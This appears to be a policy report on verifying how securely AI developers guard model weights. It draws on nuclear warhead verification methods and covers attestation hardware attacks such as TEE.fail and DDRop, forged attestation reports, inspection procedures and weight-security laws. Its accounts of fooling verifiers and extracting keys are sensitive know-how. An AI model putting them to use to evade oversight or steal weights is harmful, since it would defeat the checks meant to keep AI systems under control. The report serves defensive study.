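Template tests can detect missing plutonium without the parties agreeing on a threshold, but they require a genuine reference warhead. The parties might take one at random from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. They would then have to guard it against substitution for as long as they used it.

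### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on attribute tests from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, including intact parts of dismantled warheads. The two countries could have converted the parts into unclassified shapes first, but Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, warned that this might delay inspections by decades.

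Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, says the partners considered every measurement method they could think of, beginning with those the IAEA used on civilian plutonium. They concluded that each method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw numbers. So they agreed on an instrument that would compare each measurement with an unclassified reference value and report only whether it was higher or lower. A "security watchdog" would shut the system down if anybody opened it.

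American specialists built an early version of such an instrument and demonstrated it to a Russian delegation on a classified plutonium object. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* lists the plutonium's age and the ratio of two of its isotopes among the properties tested. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the Russians chose one sample for a repeat measurement to see whether the answer stayed the same. The Americans also showed them that the system shut itself down if someone tried to breach the barrier.

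The project's own instrument, AVNG, took much longer. A Russian weapons laboratory built it with American money and demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended (Smith and Macarthur 2019, *AVNG*). It tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. Its detectors took up nearly a whole room, whereas earlier American designs had put them in shielded boxes.

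The engineers had shown that a barrier could work, but the IAEA still had no good way to trust a machine the host had built. Mayhew and colleagues give this as one reason the initiative stalled, along with fading political interest and disagreement about what would make the removal of material irreversible.

### Torland's bomb

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working on the problem together in 2007. *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a rehearsal held in Norway in June 2009. The two countries swapped roles, so Norwegians played the nuclear state of "Torland" and British specialists played inspectors from "Luvania". They used a mock-up bomb containing radioactive cobalt, which let them practise without sharing real secrets.

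The partners designed an information barrier together, and each built one. Each had a gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered electronic unit that showed a green light if the container held the declared radioactive material and a red light if the material was missing or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted its data.

The inspectors used the barrier four times as the bomb was dismantled, and it gave the right answer each time. Between measurements they relied on cameras and seals. They mixed glitter into an adhesive on each seal and photographed the random pattern, so the hosts couldn't replace a seal with a copy. The simpler parts of the exercise caused more trouble. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the hosts had too few escorts, so some inspectors were able to take measurements unsupervised.

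Both teams still finished with high confidence. The inspectors believed that the same object had gone through the whole process without being switched. But no test could show that the object had been an "Odin" bomb to begin with. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialisation problem". The hosts supplied redacted documents about the bomb's history, but these were of limited value without supporting measurements.

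A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went less well for the inspectors, now played by Norway. According to the UK government (2012), the hosts supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. But Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't explain how the container was made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge how well a seal or a radiation detector would work on it, or how the hosts might fool the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. A barrier can keep the measurement secret, but an inspector who knows nothing about the room or the container can't tell how much to trust the green light.

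The barrier itself improved. The partners tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on international reference samples in 2014. By 2015 it could confirm in a laboratory that plutonium was weapons-grade, but they had not yet settled how to interpret its results for an unknown object at a working site.

### Two parties, one box

Both the host and the inspector have to trust the box. The host checks that it doesn't store or transmit what it measures, which Glaser and colleagues call certification. The inspector checks that the host hasn't rigged it to show a green light regardless of what is in the container, which they call authentication.

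Solving one problem tends to make the other worse. Whichever side last had the box alone could have altered it, so the other side has to search it. If the inspector brings the box, the host has to look for hidden memory and transmitters. If the host supplies it, as most arrangements assume, the inspector has to look for tampering. The box also records secret data while it works, so the host won't let the inspector take it away afterwards. Norway and the United Kingdom thought that inspectors could examine every module after use except the one that processes the data, which is the module a cheating host would tamper with.

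Designing the instrument together helps with both fears. The two sides share the plans and software, and they use simple, ordinary parts that are easy to inspect. But even if the design is sound, the machine they use may not follow it.

Inspectors can use random choice to guard against rigged instruments. Suppose the host delivers ten boxes that should be identical. The inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead and takes the other nine home, where engineers pull them apart. If the host has rigged two or more boxes, the engineers will get at least one of them. The host's best chance is to rig exactly one and hope that the inspector picks it for the measurement, which happens one time in ten. The host never has to release a box that has measured a warhead. This method assumes that the engineers can recognise a rigged box, which is harder for a modern chip than for a simple circuit.

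Inspectors also need to see the box show a red light, because a box that has only ever shown green might show green for every object. The Trilateral partners therefore planned to supply plutonium samples that would pass each test and others that would fail. These samples have to be unclassified, so they may differ considerably from the warhead parts the box will measure.

### Measuring a warhead without recording it

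An information barrier hides a secret that the instrument has already measured. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed never recording the secret. Their method, a template test, shines neutrons through a reference warhead and a test object and checks whether the same number pass through both.

The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. When a neutron strikes a tube, it may turn a droplet into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay in place for people to count. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could rig or bug. The method also requires that the host be able to put bubbles into a tube before the inspection.

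Take a single detector. With nothing in the way, the neutron source would produce 10,000 counts in it. The reference warhead blocks most of the neutrons, so only 3,000 counts get through. The inspector never learns this number. The test goes as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the total of 10,000 and on how long the source will run.
2. The host, in private, preloads two detectors with 7,000 counts each, the number that the reference warhead blocks.
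3. The inspector chooses at random which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the test object.
4. The host exposes both to the neutrons while the two sides check that the source delivers the agreed dose.
5. Both sides count the bubbles.

If the test object matches the reference, each detector ends up with about 7,000 + 3,000 = 10,000 counts. The inspector knew that number before the test, so he or she learns nothing about the warhead from it. If the host has instead substituted an object that lets through only 2,400, the total is 9,400. These counts vary randomly with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected total, here 100, so 9,400 is six standard deviations low. Chance alone would produce a result that low about once in a billion tests.

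A real test would use an array of detectors. Their preloads would form a photographic negative of the warhead, so a genuine object would bring every detector to the same total count.

The random choice in step 3 makes it risky for the host to prepare a detector to suit the fake. The host could preload that detector with 7,600 counts, since 7,600 + 2,400 is also 10,000. But if the inspector puts it behind the reference warhead, the total there is 10,600, while the fake, paired with the other detector, gives 9,400. The host escapes detection only if the inspector chooses the pairing the host wanted, and the chance of that is one in two. Over five rounds with fresh preloads, the chance falls to (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent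 after five.

The random variation in the counts could also reveal the secret. If the host preloaded exactly 7,000 counts every time, only the 3,000 from the warhead would vary, and the totals would have a standard deviation of about 55 instead of 100. An inspector who saw enough tests could square 55 to get roughly 3,000. The host must therefore produce the preload with neutrons too, so that it varies in the same way and the total has a standard deviation of 100 however many neutrons the warhead lets through.

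### When the test goes wrong

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the idea and found it less secure in practice. They show that the test protects the secret only when it succeeds. If the neutron source failed to start, the detector would still hold its 7,000 counts, and the inspector could subtract them from 10,000 to get the secret count. If the object were slightly misaligned, the outlines of its parts would show in the picture.

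A small error that repeats can reveal information over many inspections. If the source always ran 1 per cent short, the total would be about 9,970, which is indistinguishable from chance in one test. Averaged over 100 tests, the shortfall would be three standard deviations, and an inspector who knew the source ran 1 per cent short could work out the 3,000.

In the neutron test, an obvious mismatch exposes part of the preload, which makes it awkward to show the inspector a failing result. The Trilateral partners, by contrast, could show that their box rejected a dummy, because the red light revealed nothing more.

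Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the host see the results first. Someone photographs the detectors without developing the film, and the host checks in private that the counts contain no secrets. The inspector then compares the released detectors with the photographs to check that nobody has altered them. Marleau and colleagues instead suggested tipping all the detectors into a box and counting them in no particular order, which would hide the image but perhaps not everything. They also warned that if the host may withhold results, the inspector's random choice loses much of its value.

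The test still needs a genuine reference warhead. Without one, Marleau and colleagues note, the objects could all match each other and still all be empty containers. They also expected each measurement to take tens of minutes or hours, which would limit how often inspectors could repeat it. But they thought the inspector's last-minute choice could also be useful with other kinds of detector.

### Aluminium and steel

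Physicists later tried the method in a laboratory. In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a black cover, with seven bubble detectors behind it. They made ten exposures of about four minutes for each arrangement and added up the results, aiming for a total of 1,191 bubbles in each detector.

When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the totals varied no more than chance would explain. Three of the four fakes tested, made by reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube or removing one, produced differences far too large to be random. The fourth, which replaced one steel cube with aluminium, was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a mismatch that large about 1.3 per cent of the time, so a test set to wrongly reject one genuine warhead in 100 would have accepted this fake. More counts would make the test more sensitive but take longer.

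The experimenters also calculated the host's odds of cheating successfully in a larger inspection, with one reference and nine declared warheads. Suppose all nine are fakes, and a mismatched detector has a 10 per cent chance of escaping notice. The host would succeed if the one detector made for the genuine warhead ended up behind it, a one-in-ten chance, or if the measurement missed the mismatch. The total chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second round would cut that to under 4 per cent.

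The experiment supports the basic physics, but its cubes are far simpler than a warhead, and the experimenters tested them from only one angle and at one neutron energy. Other teams are working on variants. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from MIT, proposes scrambling the measurement irreversibly by physical means, without electronics or software. Goldston, in *Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties*, lists several more, including one in which the warhead's own neutrons form the image.

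### From a warhead to a company

Comparing hashes is enough to check whether two weight files are identical, so no elaborate instrument is needed. However, a match gives no evidence of how well either file is guarded.

A warhead inspector asks about the object in the container, but the security of weights depends on a whole organisation, including its backups, its cables and the people it hires. The two sides would also struggle to agree on a reference company to compare it with. Even for warheads, the neutron test can't show that a country has declared all of them, which Glaser and Goldston treat as a separate problem.

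Warheads are also easier to verify because plutonium emits radiation that its owner can't switch off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check, and that AI offers nothing comparable. But they are writing about predicting harmful behaviour, and parts of a security system are easier to measure. Still, an information barrier would be most useful where it could measure something directly instead of relying on data from the developer.

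The table lists some narrow questions that an instrument might answer.

| Question | Type of test | What the barrier would hide | What a green light would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has less than the agreed amount of data left the enclave? | Attribute, using a counter on the cable | How heavily the developer uses the model | Other cables and disks |
| Do the sampled servers have the settings that an auditor approved? | Template, using a device that reads the servers directly | The settings | Servers missing from the list |
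| Are the sampled servers free of software with known serious flaws? | Attribute | Which software the developer runs | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Did an alarm go off when a tester tried to move a dummy file? | Attribute | Where the sensors are and how they work | Routes that the tester didn't try |
| Does every logged export have two valid approvals? | Attribute | Who approved it and why | Exports missing from the log |
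| Is the guarded model the one that answers customers? | Template | The weights | Models that the developer hasn't released |

The data counter comes closest to a warhead test, and an information barrier could replace its running total with a green light. There should be a limit on the total since training began as well as on each month's total. Otherwise, under a limit of 5 gigabytes a month, a thief could send out a 20-gigabyte copy over four months while the light stayed green.

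Reading settings is harder because the device has to get them from the server, and a dishonest host could program the server to report false ones.

AI models also have a similar initialisation problem, since the developer might offer an old model for the test. Just as warhead inspectors might take their reference from a deployed missile, a verifier could collect answers from the public service at random times and check whether the guarded model reproduces them. This wouldn't help with a model the developer uses only for its own research, which may be the one most worth stealing.

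### What a red light gives away

A failed test of weight security is dangerous because the verifier learns that the weights are poorly protected, and between rival governments, the verifier may be the party most likely to steal them. In a warhead inspection, by contrast, when a test fails because the object is a fake, the inspector learns that the other side cheated.

The developer could run the test in private first and fix any faults before the official test. This is less objectionable than letting a host rehearse with a warhead, because repairing a server makes it safer. But the verifier would then learn little about how secure the server is on an ordinary day. Instead, the two sides could agree to delay the results. If the device sealed each result for 30 days, the developer would have time to fix a fault before its rival heard about it, and the rival would still learn how often the developer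 had failed.

Answers that are harmless on their own can also become sensitive in combination. After the 2009 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom warned hosts to consider what an inspector could learn by combining them. A separate light for each of 20 controls would show a hacker which ones were weak. A single light that turned green only if all 20 passed would reveal much less, but if it turned red, the verifier wouldn't know whether the fault was trivial or serious.

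Some secrets may not need a barrier. Norway and the United Kingdom suggested in 2015 that a host might share certain details of its physical security with the other side and then change its arrangements to compensate. A developer could do this with guard schedules or the position of an alarm, which it can change in a day, but not with the layout of a building or the design of a chip.

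## Can trusted hardware be believed when the developer owns it?

Inspectors can take apart a simple warhead detector before they trust its readings. A chip that signs statements about its own software is harder to check, because it has billions of transistors and the developer under inspection keeps the chip in its own building for years.

Chip makers designed trusted execution environments for a different situation, such as that of a hospital that rents a cloud server and wants to stop the cloud company from reading its patients' records. The cloud company usually owns the hardware and runs the software that manages it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that the design protects the customer from that software but still relies on the company not to tamper with the hardware.

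This is usually a reasonable bet for the hospital. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, quotes a former Google engineer who argues that no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

The developer that makes a claim about its model weights also holds the trusted hardware. The guards work for the developer, and if it is lying, they will let its technicians in. A government that backs the developer may also be able to frighten whistleblowers into silence.

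A thief who broke the hardware's protections, such as a bribed technician, could read the weights out of protected memory. A dishonest developer already has the weights, so it would use the break to forge evidence, running a copy on an ordinary server while showing the verifier a report from a protected one. If a regulator controlled the key broker, a forged report would also make the broker release the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine.

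### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Since autumn 2025, university researchers have published four attacks that need only cheap equipment and brief access to the inside of a server. SGX and TDX are Intel's protected environments, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. DDR5 is the current generation of server memory, and DDR4 is an older one.

| Attack | Published | What it defeated | Equipment cost | Effect on attestation |
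|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Put Intel's SGX attestation keys at risk |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Exposed a signing key; forged reports passed Intel's own checking software |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | About $1,000 | Exposed keys, in some cases on fully updated machines |
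| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX, Intel Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | Made Intel TDX sign false reports |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers built the device with colleagues at Birmingham. BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD's protection, needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD fixed the weakness behind BadRAM in software, but Battering RAM got past those fixes.

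TEE.fail is the attack most directly relevant to AI. Nvidia's protected mode for AI chips relies partly on the main processor beside them. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that keys taken from that processor let an attacker defeat Nvidia's checks and run AI workloads "without any TEE protections". A dishonest developer would want to do this. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack takes about 15 minutes. The researchers filled one forged report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

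*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker may not need to steal a key. After someone spends a few minutes installing the attack device, the rest of the attack runs in software, and the Intel processor signs a report that describes a backdoored virtual machine as a trusted one. In 2025 Intel pointed to an optional, stronger memory mode as extra protection against Battering RAM. That mode would stop DDRop from reading another customer's memory, but not from forging the report. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack of its kind to work on the memory in today's cloud servers.

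The $159 covers only parts, and the research behind the device took far more skill than money. But De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their designs, so later attackers can skip much of that work. RAND assumes that even an SL1 attacker has a budget of $1,000. The data centre's physical security keeps most people from trying these attacks, but a developer controls access to its own data centre.

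Before WireTap and TEE.fail, several blockchain networks let anyone join who could present a valid attestation report. The Ritual employee looked at how networks responded to the two attacks and found that every network that published a response either already had extra admission checks or added them.

### What the makers had promised

The makers answered most of these findings by saying their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel (2025) said that Battering RAM and WireTap fell outside the protection it offers and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position after the TEE.fail attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*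 gives the same answer to a team that included KU Leuven researchers. Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm, whose designs many other chip companies use, doesn't cover physical access either. Nvidia learned of TEE.fail in June 2025 and acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

This is less evasive than it may sound. Intel had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and both companies had accepted weaker cryptographic guarantees so they could protect a server's whole memory at full speed. Their customers mostly rent from large cloud companies with armed guards and biometric locks. But the weakness is in the hardware, so it will last as long as the affected machines stay in use.

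Intel advises anyone relying on its attestation reports to find out how well the owner physically protects the machine. A verifier who follows this advice has to inspect the building before trusting the reports, although attestation was supposed to reduce the need for such inspections.

### Attacks through software

Makers do treat software attacks as their responsibility, but several of those also appeared in 2026, all against AMD's SEV-SNP. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of the first processors to support SEV-SNP. AMD had tied these keys to the firmware version so that a machine running old firmware couldn't pose as an updated one. Anyone with the seed could presumably get around this protection, so a verifier should probably reject this generation of chips altogether.

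In September, *Mior* (2026) showed that malicious management software could forge valid reports, again without touching the hardware. In November, *SKYFALL* showed how to read data from protected virtual machines, and AMD has given that flaw an official number. These attacks require control of the server's software, which a developer has by default.

A verifier can require the latest updates and reject reports from machines without them. This protects against known flaws, but a state that found a flaw before anyone published it could forge reports that no existing update would block.

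### Gaps in today's AI chips

The draft SL5 standard would require more of AI chips than current products deliver. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the protected part of the main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. An attacker who compromises the processor is therefore much closer to compromising the AI chip. The draft would require the AI chip to keep the rest of the server out of its memory by itself, whatever the server's software does.

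An attacker could also combine approved operations in an order that leaks the weights, even if the chip correctly checks that each operation is on the approved list. Current products cannot prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that firmware could enforce an approved sequence of tasks, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, or that developers could merge operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of blocks leaks the weights.

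The draft also calls for tamper protection around the computing cores, where the weights are unencrypted. Commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so a buyer can't just order a chip that meets this requirement. Such features have to go into the design before manufacture, which takes years. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time for deployment in 2028 or 2029.

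Outsiders would struggle to confirm an improvement. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study that had to reconstruct how Nvidia's system works, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin generation extends encryption to a whole rack of chips. That should help protect the connections between chips, but encrypting those connections doesn't protect a core that is working on unencrypted weights.

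Chip makers seem able to build in protection against physical attack when customers ask for it. On 12 November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes them as a defence against sophisticated physical attacks, and Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, says the protection includes the back of the silicon. The new chips offer the processing capabilities of the Versal AI Edge series, which is for equipment outside data centres, so nobody is likely to train a leading model on them. But the announcement suggests that excluding physical attack is partly a commercial choice.

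### A report from somebody's garage

A valid report identifies the software on a genuine chip but doesn't reliably show where the chip is or who can open its case. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the Ritual employee points out that anyone could run it on suitable hardware in a basement and get a report that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a user could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp. A custodian that releases keys to model weights over such a connection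 would need to rule out the same flaw.

Intel has specified a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a machine's owner signs a statement that it controls that processor. The tools had not shipped when the Ritual employee wrote, and AMD had announced nothing similar. The endorsement would work well for a hospital that trusts the security of Google's data centers. For model weights, the owner is the developer being inspected, so its signature adds little, and the endorsement would have to come from an inspector who had seen the machine. A project called Proof of Cloud already does roughly this for a few machines, using human witnesses to confirm which provider controls them. The witnesses have to check each processor individually, so the method doesn't scale.

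### Sealing the rack

Occasional visits would do little against an attack that takes 15 minutes. An inspector who spent eight hours on site every month, at unpredictable times, would have about a 1 per cent chance of being there during the attack. Seals and sensors suit the problem better because they work all the time.

The order of work matters because a developer could extract keys before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors would first check the servers for added devices, X-raying a sample. They would then close the racks inside a tamper-detecting enclosure, and only after that make each processor generate a new identity and record it. Intel's processors have a reset that does this and invalidates endorsements of the old identity. A reset would not help if somebody had already obtained a permanent secret from the chip, as happened with AMD's early processors, so it would be safer for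 inspectors to receive the chips straight from the factory.

Repairs are the main practical difficulty. If a site had 12,500 servers and repaired 1 per cent of them a month, somebody would open an enclosure about four times a day, and an inspector would have to be present each time.

How the enclosure should respond to a break-in depends on who the verifier fears. If the worry is theft, the enclosure has to erase the keys at once, because the weights may already be gone by the time anyone reads a record of the break-in. A lasting record may be enough against a dishonest developer, provided the inspectors can read it and the developer can't reset it. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions enclosures that prevent attacks or at least detect and record them, and says that adding layers of protection could make secret tampering harder even if no single layer is unbeatable.

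### How soon better hardware could arrive

Few of the groups working on stronger hardware have published schedules, so most of the dates below are rough estimates. The date for the weight module's tamper resistance is instead based on the specialists' figure of 18 months to four years, assuming work started at the end of 2026.

| Proposal | What exists | Likely date for AI servers |
|---|---|---|
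| Inspected and sealed racks | Seals, cameras and lockable racks, but no agreed routine | 2027, with a willing developer |
| Independent registration of chips | A specification from Intel; human witnesses for a few machines | 2027 or 2028 |
| Tamper-detecting enclosures | Small devices that hold banks' keys; research on larger ones | 2028 to 2030 |
| Formal verification | Proofs about small components | Already usable for small parts; well after 2030 for a whole AI chip |
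| Secure weight module | A concept | Mid-2028 to late 2030 for the tamper resistance; later for the whole module |
| Open chip designs | Research programmes lasting several years | After 2030 |

Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the hardware that engineers still have to design and manufacture. The parts are familiar, but a rack of AI chips needs constant cooling and regular repair, while the tamper-proof boxes that hold a bank's cryptographic keys produce little heat and rarely need opening.

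Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. At the AViD workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how making proofs easier to produce could do much to eliminate flaws in software and hardware. A proof could have ruled out some of the software attacks of 2026. It would probably not have stopped DDRop, because a proof holds only under its assumptions, and chip designers had assumed that nobody would interfere with the memory.

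An open chip design would let both sides look for backdoors, but they would still have to show that the finished chip matches it. Baker and colleagues treat this as an unsolved research problem. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open hardware and on ways to examine a chip without destroying it. Developing its signing device alone is a four-year programme, and the full design still needs a feasibility study.

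The secure weight module would combine several of these ideas in a device simple enough to check. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it just above formal verification in importance, but left it out of their ten most cost-effective priorities. Even on the fast schedule, its tamper protection would be ready only just in time for the SL5 draft's target of 2028 or 2029. A developer that wants attested weights before then will have to use ordinary AI chips and protect them with guards and seals.

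### Who holds the root keys

Every attestation depends on a root key, which the manufacturer uses to certify the keys of individual chips. Anybody who controls the root key can certify a chip that doesn't exist. A program could then pose as that chip and sign whatever its owner liked, and the verifier's checks would all pass. The AMD primer acknowledges that users have to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, has no exploitable flaws in its security firmware and issues authentic certificates.

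A government might force a manufacturer to help it cheat. The Ritual employee thinks that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they ship, and that American authorities could demand them in secret. The post calls its argument about keys speculative, but notes that the government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. Even without proof that the government had ever demanded a chipmaker's keys, the possibility that it could do so secretly would be reason enough for a Chinese official to doubt American chips.

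In an American data centre full of Nvidia chips, the developer and the manufacturer are both under US jurisdiction, so a Chinese verifier would be relying on evidence that the US government could falsify through both companies. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei chips in China. If a Chinese data centre used Nvidia chips, the host and the manufacturer would be under different governments and the Americans might believe the chips' reports, but the Chinese government would have to worry about what else the chips could do.

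Shared control of the keys would remove part of the risk. Each government could keep its own register of chips that its inspectors had seen, and a report would count only if the chip were on both registers. Neither side could then use a made-up chip to produce a valid report. The host could still extract the key from a real chip, and the manufacturer might have kept a copy of the key. Researchers are developing chips that regenerate their key from tiny physical irregularities in the silicon, so that the factory has no stored key to copy. The two governments would still have to make sure that the chip contained no hidden way to read the key out.

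Whether it helps to use hardware from both countries depends on what the extra hardware does. When several independent devices check the same evidence, a single uncompromised one can expose a false report. But every device that holds the unencrypted weights is another that could leak them, so a verifier's own hardware should handle signatures and hashes without access to the weights.

### Tests for SL3, SL4 and SL5

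RAND's SL3 attackers are ten professionals, or one insider, with up to $1 million and several months. An auditor could use existing equipment to test hardware against a team with those resources. The auditor would put dummy weights on a working rack, hire the team, give it the help of one technician with ordinary access, and see whether it could read the weights or get the verifier to accept a forged report. Servers without special enclosures would almost certainly fail, since one technician with $159 of parts may be able to defeat them. Sealed racks that no one may open alone might well pass. If they survived several attempts, attestation could reasonably support an ordinary audit of a developer that the auditor has no particular reason to suspect.

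A test for SL4 should assume that the developer, or a government behind it, may cheat. About 100 specialists with $10 million would have the sealed servers in their own laboratory for a year and try to extract a key while leaving the enclosure looking untouched. Inspectors would then examine a mixture of opened and unopened enclosures without knowing which were which. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 95 per cent of break-ins, they would have to identify all of 59 opened enclosures, with few false alarms among the unopened ones. Nobody can run this test yet because there is no server enclosure to submit to it, so a verifier shouldn't accept an SL4 claim that depends on attestation today.

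No public test could fully establish that hardware is secure at SL5, because attackers at that level know things that public researchers don't and might also have the chip manufacturer's help. According to the account of the AViD workshop, signed evidence from chips in a data centre controlled by such an adversary probably isn't enough on its own.

A more useful SL5 exercise would give the red team a genuine signing key so that it could forge attestation reports. The testers would see whether the seals, the cap on outgoing data and the verifier's own measurements still revealed the deception or kept the weights inside. If they did, attestation could serve as an additional check whose failure both governments could tolerate. Otherwise, the arrangement's security would depend on a key that one government might obtain with a single secret order to a manufacturer.

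## Who may inspect, and can inspection itself leak the secrets?

Seals on server racks and caps on outgoing cables convince nobody unless an outsider is allowed into the building to check them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on the security of advanced models' weights, but only Illinois and the EU provide for outside review of that security.

### What the law requires in December 2026

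All three American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and place the main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers will run the same systems in those states and in the rest of the country.

Each law requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". None of the laws sets a minimum level of protection. A developer that promised to stop amateur hackers, and did so, would apparently comply even if any competent criminal could copy its best model. The states can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a modest promise is also the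 safest one legally.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. The unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, though an earlier draft did. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wanted yearly outside audits to start in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to describe their security practices "in detail". The governor signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator may add reporting rules, but it has no power to inspect data centres.

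The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on the same day, but developers need not publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points to the yearly audit as a notable difference from the other two states' laws. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict their notes and copies.

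The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. Illinois officials also receive a redacted copy, and the Act gives them no express right to the full one. A private auditor may therefore know more about a developer's weaknesses than the state that ordered the audit.

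European law is more specific about security. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A code of practice describes one way to comply, but developers may choose another, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the code, asks developers to name the attackers they intend to stop. These have to include insiders and outside groups of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is very close to RAND's SL3. Developers add hostile states only if they expect those states to attack. The code also lists protections for unreleased weights: a register of every device that holds a copy, encryption in storage and in transit, strict limits on who can reach the weights, and confidential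 computing "as appropriate". A developer needs outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and presumably the developer decides whether it is.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92* (2026), the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the Commission to demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including access equal to or greater than that of the developer's own employees. When it picks an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not mention surprise visits to a data centre.

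One of these powers can conflict with weight security. The Commission may order a developer to switch off any logs that would record the Commission's access, so that the developer can't learn what the evaluators are testing. But a security team would use the same logs to notice somebody copying the weights, so without them a thief with an evaluator's password could go undetected. The order can't go further than the evaluation requires, so the Commission could hide what its evaluators type and still let the developer count how many bytes leave.

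| Law | Duty to protect weights | Outside inspector | What the public sees | Deadline for reporting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Publish a framework and follow it | None | The framework | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same, with practices described in detail | None | The framework | 72 hours, on the same condition |
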